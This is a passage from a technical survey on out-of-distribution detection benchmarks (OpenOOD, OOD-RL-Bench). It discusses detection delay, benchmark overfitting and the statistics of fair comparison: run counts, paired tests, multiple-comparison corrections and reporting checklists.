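Tests that compare the steps before a fault with the steps after it have a problem that ordinary image tests don't. The last part of a flight differs from the first even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can score well just by recognising late steps. One of the eight detectors measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. When Mittag and colleagues applied it to flights without any fault, it separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812.

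Comparing each step after the fault begins with the same step of a matching flight without the fault reduced one detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. The best detector, PEDM, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action, and gives a high score when the prediction is wrong.

The benchmark also measures detection delay, the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm after it. If no alarm comes, the delay counts as 334 steps, the rest of the flight. These are averages over the nine faults:

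| Detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The detector with the best AUROC is the slowest. When a fault exaggerated every movement of the craft, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took an average of 297 steps to detect the fault, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. An agent that needs to hand over control before it crashes would be much better off with the time-series detector.

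However, the delays partly reflect how the thresholds were chosen. PEDM raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the highest score from a set of normal flights reserved for setting the threshold. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores, which is easier to exceed. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms, so the table does not show that its scores respond slowly.

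An average delay also combines late alarms with missing ones. An average of 167 steps could come from a detector that always raises the alarm halfway through the remaining flight, or from one that responds immediately in half of the flights and never in the others. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero, so a reader needs the false-alarm rate at the same threshold to interpret a delay. Mittag and colleagues also calculate false alarms on fault-free flights.

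Experimenters also choose how severe to make each fault. Increasing the severity of the exaggerated movements from 0.1 to 0.8 raised PEDM's AUROC from 0.608 to 0.927, so an average over nine faults depends on the severity chosen for each one. The experiment used only one environment and one trained policy, and Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as an example of what the framework can produce, not as a general result.

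The 2019 framework could also have included a delay metric, since its driving images come in sequences. Henriksson and colleagues note that a detector could use the preceding frames, but their metrics treat each image separately.

### The present standing of OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues planned a second version that would add object detection, image segmentation and language tasks. Research from 2026 still uses the version 1.5 tests. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, reports results on all four standard tests.

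Two studies can use OpenOOD's data and still run different tests. Lee and Kang follow its splits and its near and far groups, but they wrote their own versions of the competing detectors and trained their own CIFAR-100 networks. They also list three places where their CIFAR data differs from the official release. These choices suit their study, which compares ways of fitting a detector under identical conditions, but their figures for KNN or Mahalanobis are not interchangeable with those on the leaderboard.

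Rozumnyi and colleagues' ImageNet set, from September 2026, adds harder outliers but does not replace OpenOOD. It covers only one inlier dataset, and they plan to release the images once their paper is accepted.

### The case against a fixed benchmark

If everyone uses the same test for years, some methods will do well on it by chance. On far outliers for CIFAR-10, the energy score's standard deviation between runs was 0.92 points, so an average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.53. If 20 teams each proposed a training change that had no effect and reported an average of three runs, the best of the 20 averages would typically be one point above the true value. That is twice the energy score's actual lead over maximum softmax probability on the same test.

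For the full ImageNet, OpenOOD avoids this kind of noise by supplying trained networks. But researchers can then adapt their detectors to those particular networks. Krumpl and colleagues suspect this happened with ReAct and ASH. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* similarly claims that several existing detectors overfit to particular visual statistics, though this claim helps the case for its own method.

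The extent of overfitting to the test images is less certain. On the new set by Rozumnyi and colleagues, even the best detector for each of eight trained classifiers accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the outliers, at a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers. This shows that the images are difficult, but not that the detectors had overfitted to the older sets. The images come from ImageNet's validation set, where people had mistaken every one of them for a known class, so they should be hard for any detector. Demonstrating overfitting would require collecting new outliers in the same way as the old ones and finding that the performance of recent methods drops more than the baseline's.

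The evidence about tuning is better. Lee and Kang found that choosing one constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers hardly inflates the score. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* compares the official tuning with an inlier-only procedure for ReAct, ASH, KNN and two other detectors. The results were generally similar, and the inlier-only procedure sometimes did better. This suggests that the supplied validation outliers give these detectors little unfair help, even though they come from the same collections as some test outliers.

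A second objection is that the data are too narrow. OpenOOD's standard tests contain objects, animals, plants, digits, textures and scenes, but no medical scans or road hazards. The tests also exclude detectors based on generative models, which Zhang and colleagues considered less competitive and hard to scale to ImageNet. ODIN's results varied widely over the 150 outlier datasets of Zhang, Deng and Zheng, so six datasets cannot represent all the outliers a system might encounter.

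Lee and Kang provide some direct evidence that the collection is too small. They fitted detectors to a growing number of outlier datasets and tested them on a dataset they had left out. The gap between the usual score and the score on the left-out dataset shrank with every dataset they added, and was still shrinking when they had no more to add. A benchmark with more sources of outliers would therefore assess detectors that learn from outliers more realistically.

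A fixed benchmark also keeps its errors. SSB-hard is still in the ImageNet tests despite its contamination, and some of the inliers are mislabeled too. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not match with any ImageNet class. They confirmed 655 as outliers, judged 962 to be inliers and left 980 undecided. OpenOOD takes its inliers from this validation set, so about 1.3% of them are outliers. A perfect detector would lose about 0.7 points of AUROC by flagging them. That loss matters little while the best scores on near outliers are around 80%, but it is larger than many reported improvements on easier datasets.

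One answer to these objections is to let users change the benchmark. Henriksson and colleagues suggest adding datasets for particular applications and leaving out irrelevant cases, and Mittag and colleagues designed their software so that anyone can add detectors, faults or environments. This helps a car maker, who needs to know how a detector handles fog more than how it handles pictures of butterflies. But if every paper selects its own cases, the results are again hard to compare, which is the problem the benchmarks were meant to solve.

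Numbered versions are a better compromise for research. OpenOOD v1.5 removed a dataset that was biased against the baseline, corrected the training outliers and added repeated runs. It also made many older scores obsolete, so someone has to rerun the old methods for each new version, as Zhang and colleagues did. Researchers can then report full results on the current version for comparison with other work, and add results on outliers from their own application, without averaging the two together.

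Narrow data are also less of a problem for some questions than for others. If two detectors run on the same network and the same images, their scores show which did better on that test, however unrepresentative the images are. But they don't show that the winner is the best choice for a different network or another kind of outlier.

### What each proposal fixes and leaves free

| | 2019 framework | OpenOOD v1 | OpenOOD v1.5 | OOD-RL-Bench |
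|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Six cases, three of them with driving in fog, rain or darkness | Nine benchmarks, including industrial defects and split datasets | Four standard and two full-spectrum tests | Nine faults in one simulated environment |
| Known classes or normal scenes under covariate shift | Outliers | No separate test | Inliers in the full-spectrum tests | Sensor noise and other disturbances count as outliers |
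| Classifier or policy | The same for all detectors in a case, but free to differ between papers | One architecture per inlier dataset | A fixed training recipe, or supplied networks for the full ImageNet | One supplied policy |
| Outliers before the test | Not allowed to influence the detector | Validation outliers, and training outliers that overlap with the test | Separate classes for training and validation, partly from the test collections | None; thresholds come from normal flights |
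| Metrics | Four plots and seven metrics, outliers positive | AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, inliers positive | AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, outliers positive | AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 at matching times, and detection delay |
| Runs | Not specified | One | Three, or one for the full ImageNet | One policy, with 20 flights per fault |
| Main choices left to the user | Classifier, its training, number of runs, which cases to use | Number of runs, changes to the training | Other networks, changes to the training, which tests to report | Environment, policy, severity of faults, rule for setting thresholds |

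## How many runs, and what reporting, does a fair comparison need?

OpenOOD v1.5 uses one to three training runs, and whether that is enough depends on the size of the lead a paper wants to establish. In the first version of OpenOOD, according to a table by Szyc and colleagues, the best detector led the second-best by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.5 points of AUROC in the eight groups of tests. Chance can produce leads of this size because the test set is a sample of the possible images and the classifier is one of many that the same training could have produced.

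### Test images and training runs

When Szyc and colleagues redrew their 10,000 test outliers, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.11 to 0.27 points. The full sampling error is somewhat larger, because the inliers stayed the same and the draws overlapped. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so on a set of 655 photographs, like the one by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the standard deviation would be about four times as large, or 0.4 to 1.1 points.

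Changing the seed had a larger effect, with standard deviations of 0.42 to 14.89 points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. If σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_test the one from sampling test images, the average of k runs on one test set has a variance of about

σ_run² / k + σ_test².

More runs reduce only the first term, and more images reduce only the second.

The balance is different for ordinary classification. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks with images, text and proteins, and repeated the training 200 times for each source of randomness. Resampling the data caused the most variation in performance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. On three of the tasks, the effect of resampling roughly matched √(a(1 − a)/n), the standard error of an accuracy a measured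 on n test examples. For Szyc's ResNet, with an accuracy of 92.73% on 10,000 images, the formula gives 0.26 points, almost the same as the 0.27 between seeds. A researcher used to comparing accuracies could therefore underestimate how much the training run matters for outlier detection.

OpenOOD v1.5 offers a rough check on the leads in the first version. The table shows the leads in AUROC points for the four CIFAR comparisons. A negative lead means the second-best detector moved ahead of the former winner.

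| Test | Best and second-best in version 1 | Lead in version 1 | Lead in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | KNN, ViM | 2.5 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-100, near | Maximum logit, maximum softmax probability | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, far | ViM, KNN | 0.2 | −0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, far | KNN, ViM | 0.1 | −0.52 |

The two larger leads remained and the two smaller ones reversed. The versions also differ in code and validation data, so chance may not be the only cause.

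### A worked example

With SVHN as outliers for CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 85.77 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.09. Maximum logit had 84.35 and 1.51. The difference is 1.42 points. If the two sets of ten runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.09²/10 + 1.51²/10) = 0.59.

The standard deviations are also estimates, so the interval uses a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which is about 2.1 here. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 1.42 ± 1.25, or about 0.2 to 2.7. Maximum softmax probability probably has the higher average on this test, but its lead could be anywhere from negligible to almost twice the measured value.

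With three runs and the same means and standard deviations, the standard error rises to 1.08 and the multiplier to about 2.9. The interval becomes −1.7 to 4.5, so either detector could be clearly better.

These intervals assume that results are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for a detector that usually works and occasionally fails. A paper should therefore show every run as well as the mean.

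### Comparing detectors on the same networks

In fact, Szyc and colleagues ran all detectors on the same ten networks, so the two sets of results are not independent. A network that places house numbers far from its known classes is likely to help both detectors. A paired analysis removes this shared effect by calculating the difference between the detectors on each network and then the average and standard deviation of those differences. If ρ is the correlation between the detectors' results, the variance of the difference is

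σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The paper doesn't print the results of individual runs, so the table shows what the interval would be for two possible correlations.

| Analysis | 95% interval, ten runs | 95% interval, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 0.2 to 2.7 | −1.7 to 4.5 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | −1.9 to 4.8 |
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.9 | −0.3 to 3.2 |

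Pairing helps at either correlation with ten runs, but with three it helps only if the correlation is high, because three differences give a poor estimate of the standard deviation and the multiplier rises to 4.3. Pairing can make the interval wider if one detector tends to do well on the networks where the other does badly.

Pairing the scores by network can reveal a consistent difference that an unpaired analysis misses. In the near-outlier results, with CIFAR-100 as outliers, the energy score averaged 87.77 and maximum logit 87.74, both with a standard deviation of 0.42. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives an interval of −0.4 to 0.4 for the difference. But the energy score ranked above maximum logit on all ten networks. If each method were equally likely to rank higher on any network, the probability of one of them ranking higher on all ten would be 0.002.

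The lead is therefore consistent, but 0.03 points is too small to matter when choosing a detector. The lead also depends on the test. On the MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers, maximum logit beat the energy score with all ten seeds. Repeating the training makes a result more certain for one architecture and dataset pair, but does not show that the result holds for others.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend accepting an improvement only if the new method is likely enough to beat the old one in a single run. The energy score would pass this test even though it leads by only 0.03 points, so a paper needs to report the size of a lead as well as how often it occurs. Winning three runs out of three is also weak evidence, because one or the other of two equally good detectors would do so a quarter of the time. The probability that one of them wins every run falls below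 5% only with six or more runs.

### How many runs are enough?

The number depends on the ratio between the lead and the standard deviation of the paired differences. The standard calculation for a paired t-test gives the number of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the 5% level:

| Size of the lead | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Equal to the standard deviation of the differences | 10 |
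| Half of it | 34 |
| A fifth of it | 199 |

In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 would give the differences a standard deviation of 1.35 points. Ten runs would then be about right for a lead of 1.4 points, but a lead of 0.5 points would need almost 60. By contrast, three runs are plenty on near outliers for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5, because KNN leads maximum softmax probability by 2.61 points and neither method's score varies by more than 0.25.

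A pilot with a few runs can give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines tests of a tool for interpreting language models, calls three seeds the minimum for separating the sources of variation and warns that the estimates of each source's share are imprecise. Only nine of the 34 metrics it audited had the same winner with all three seeds.

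What changes between runs also matters. If ten runs use different initial weights but the same training images, any advantage that one detector gets from those particular images appears in all ten, and averaging does not remove it. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore advise varying as many things as possible at once, including the data split, the order of the images and the search for training settings. Repeating the whole search for every run takes a great deal of computation. They found that a procedure using about one fifty-first as much computation came closer to the full one when it varied more of the other sources of variation.

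For outlier detection, this conflicts with using official data splits, which make results comparable between papers. One solution is to use the official split for the main table and random splits to test whether the winning method depends on the split. This second test is worthwhile because the split can have a large effect. For maximum logit on MobileNet, with CIFAR-10 as outliers, Szyc and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.81 points across splits, compared with 0.54 across seeds. But the average also differed by more than four points between the two experiments, so something besides the split may have changed.

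### Comparing ranks over many datasets

A lead of one point can be large on one dataset and trivial on another. The Friedman test avoids this problem by ranking the detectors separately on each dataset and testing whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With N datasets, k detectors and an average rank of Rⱼ for detector j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)².

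Across the 16 dataset pairs of Tajwar and colleagues, the average ranks are 1.34 for Mahalanobis, 1.91 for ODIN and 2.75 for maximum softmax probability, where 1 is best. The Friedman statistic for these ranks is 16.0. If the three methods performed equally well, a value at least this high would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

The test assumes that the 16 pairs are independent, but they share only three inlier datasets. Six pairs have SVHN as inliers, and the detectors come in nearly the same order on all six. Averaging the results for each inlier dataset first leaves only three rankings. Mahalanobis comes first in all three, but the statistic falls to 4.7, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 19% of the time. This is much weaker evidence that the detectors differ on new inlier datasets than the first calculation gave.

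Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank 22 detectors on combinations of inlier dataset, outlier dataset, training method and metric, then apply the Friedman test to the rankings. If the test finds a difference, they compare the detectors two at a time with Conover's test, which also uses ranks, and form groups in which no two detectors differ significantly. A detector can belong to several groups, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A and C differ. Two detectors in the same group aren't necessarily equally good, since a test with little data would group almost all of them together.

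### Correcting for many comparisons

Twenty-two detectors form 231 pairs. If all the detectors were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 12 false findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by m, the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

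The three detectors of Tajwar and colleagues show the difference, if we again treat the 16 pairs as independent. A sign test counts the wins and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven.

| Comparison | Wins | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis and maximum softmax probability | 14 to 2 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ODIN and maximum softmax probability | 14 to 2 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
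| Mahalanobis and ODIN | 12 to 3, one tie | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Holm's method accepts all three differences, and Bonferroni rejects the last.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not correct for multiple testing in the comparisons that define their main groups. Uncorrected tests find too many differences, so they exclude detectors from the leading group too easily. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied Holm's method as a check, every leading group kept its members and some could gain new ones. Inclusion in a leading group is therefore well supported, but exclusion is not.

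Another part of the study uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction. This test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. A method that wins slightly on most comparisons but loses badly on a few can pass it despite a worse mean, so the study also tests the difference in means. A safety engineer may care more about those few bad losses than about the usual result.

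### What to report

Statistics cannot make a comparison fair if the two papers followed different procedures. Readers need the following details to check for such differences and to repeat the test.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Task definition | Fog over a known object makes an outlier in some tests and an inlier in others. |
| Dataset versions and the file names of removed images | OpenOOD's near outliers for ImageNet changed completely between versions. A count of removed images is not enough to rebuild a test set. |
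| Preprocessing, including the resizing method | A different resizing method moved the Gram-matrix detector from first place to last. |
| Numbers of inliers and outliers | AUPR, precision, coverage and AURC all depend on the ratio. |
| Positive class | The same detector on the same images can have an FPR95 of 57.5% or 71.6%. |
| Exact architecture, with any changes for small images | Maximum logit's AUROC ranged from 70% to 89% on three public versions of a ResNet. |
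| Full training recipe: loss, optimiser, learning rates, weight decay, batch size, augmentation and number of epochs | Networks with almost the same accuracy but different augmentation gave opposite rankings. |
| Stopping rule and the data it uses | The AUROC can keep fluctuating after accuracy has settled. |
| Seeds and the result of every run | A mean can hide a failed run. |
| Accuracy of every network | It shows how much of a combined score comes from the classifier, and an unexpected value can reveal an unreported change in training. |
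| Tuning data and the settings tried | A detector tuned on the test source has an advantage that new outliers would remove. |
| Outlier scores for every test image, with the classifier's answers | Other researchers can calculate any metric, pair the results or remove an image that later proves mislabelled. |

A paper should also state how it calculated the standard deviation. The sample formula divides by the number of runs minus one, but some software divides by the number of runs, which makes the result 18% smaller with three runs. The rank statistics of Szyc and colleagues match the second formula. If they also used it for AUROC, the interval for ten runs in the worked example would start at 0.1 instead of 0.2.

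Most of the list fits in a configuration file. Zhang and colleagues give the main training settings of OpenOOD v1.5 in the paper and publish files and scripts for repeating each training run. Szyc and colleagues also give many settings only in their public code. This works as long as the code stays available and matches the version that produced the results, so a paper should name that version.

Raw scores take up little space. Seven detectors run on ten networks and 20,000 test images produce 1.4 million scores, or about 11 megabytes in 64-bit precision. If these scores had been published, the paired example could have used the real correlation instead of assumed values.

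### When training is too expensive to repeat

Computing time is a weak reason for doing only a few runs with small networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained 56 ResNet-18 networks in about 140 hours on one modest graphics processor, or 2.5 hours each, so ten runs would take about a day. They also avoided a lot of training by reusing 250 networks from an earlier project.

Large networks are difficult to train repeatedly, as Szyc and colleagues acknowledge. Extracting more information from each run might reduce the number of runs needed. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) examines this idea for ordinary accuracy, with 50 runs in each setting. For outlier detection, the logs would need to contain something that predicts the AUROC. Final accuracy is unlikely to be enough, since it barely changes between seeds that give very different AUROCs.

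Post-hoc detectors can use public checkpoints, which are trained networks released by others. Testing takes much less compute than training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier processed 47 ImageNet networks in about 13 hours, or 17 minutes each. Krumpl and colleagues used 56 public ResNet-50 networks in the same way and reported each detector's average rank with a 95% interval. SCALE had an average rank of 5.15 (4.08 to 6.22), and the Gram-matrix detector had 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). Because both ran on the same networks, the overlap between these intervals does not show whether they differ. A paired interval would be more informative.

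Public checkpoints usually differ in their training recipes as well as their seeds. Testing a detector on them can show whether it works across the kinds of network people publish, but not how much its result would vary if someone repeated one recipe. Several checkpoints from the same research group may share most of their training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated networks.

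If only one checkpoint exists, researchers can resample the test images to get an interval for the difference between two detectors on that network. They should draw the same images for both detectors and state that the interval excludes variation from training. A smaller version of the task can give a rough idea of that variation. On near outliers for the full ImageNet, ASH leads ReAct by 0.79 points on OpenOOD's single ResNet-50. On the 200-class version, where Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, ReAct's standard deviation was 0.98 points. A different training run could therefore plausibly reverse the order on the full dataset, although the smaller test also uses a smaller network.

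Another option when compute is limited is to fine-tune a public model several times, as Szyc and colleagues did with BERT. All the runs start from the same pretrained weights, so this measures only the variation from fine-tuning, but that variation alone gave a standard deviation of 11.79 points for maximum softmax probability.

These savings help least with methods that change how the network is trained. Each of these methods needs its own networks, and using the same seed for two methods does not make their networks comparable in the way that sharing one network does. If researchers can do only one large run of such a method, they can report its score but cannot estimate how much a second run would change it.
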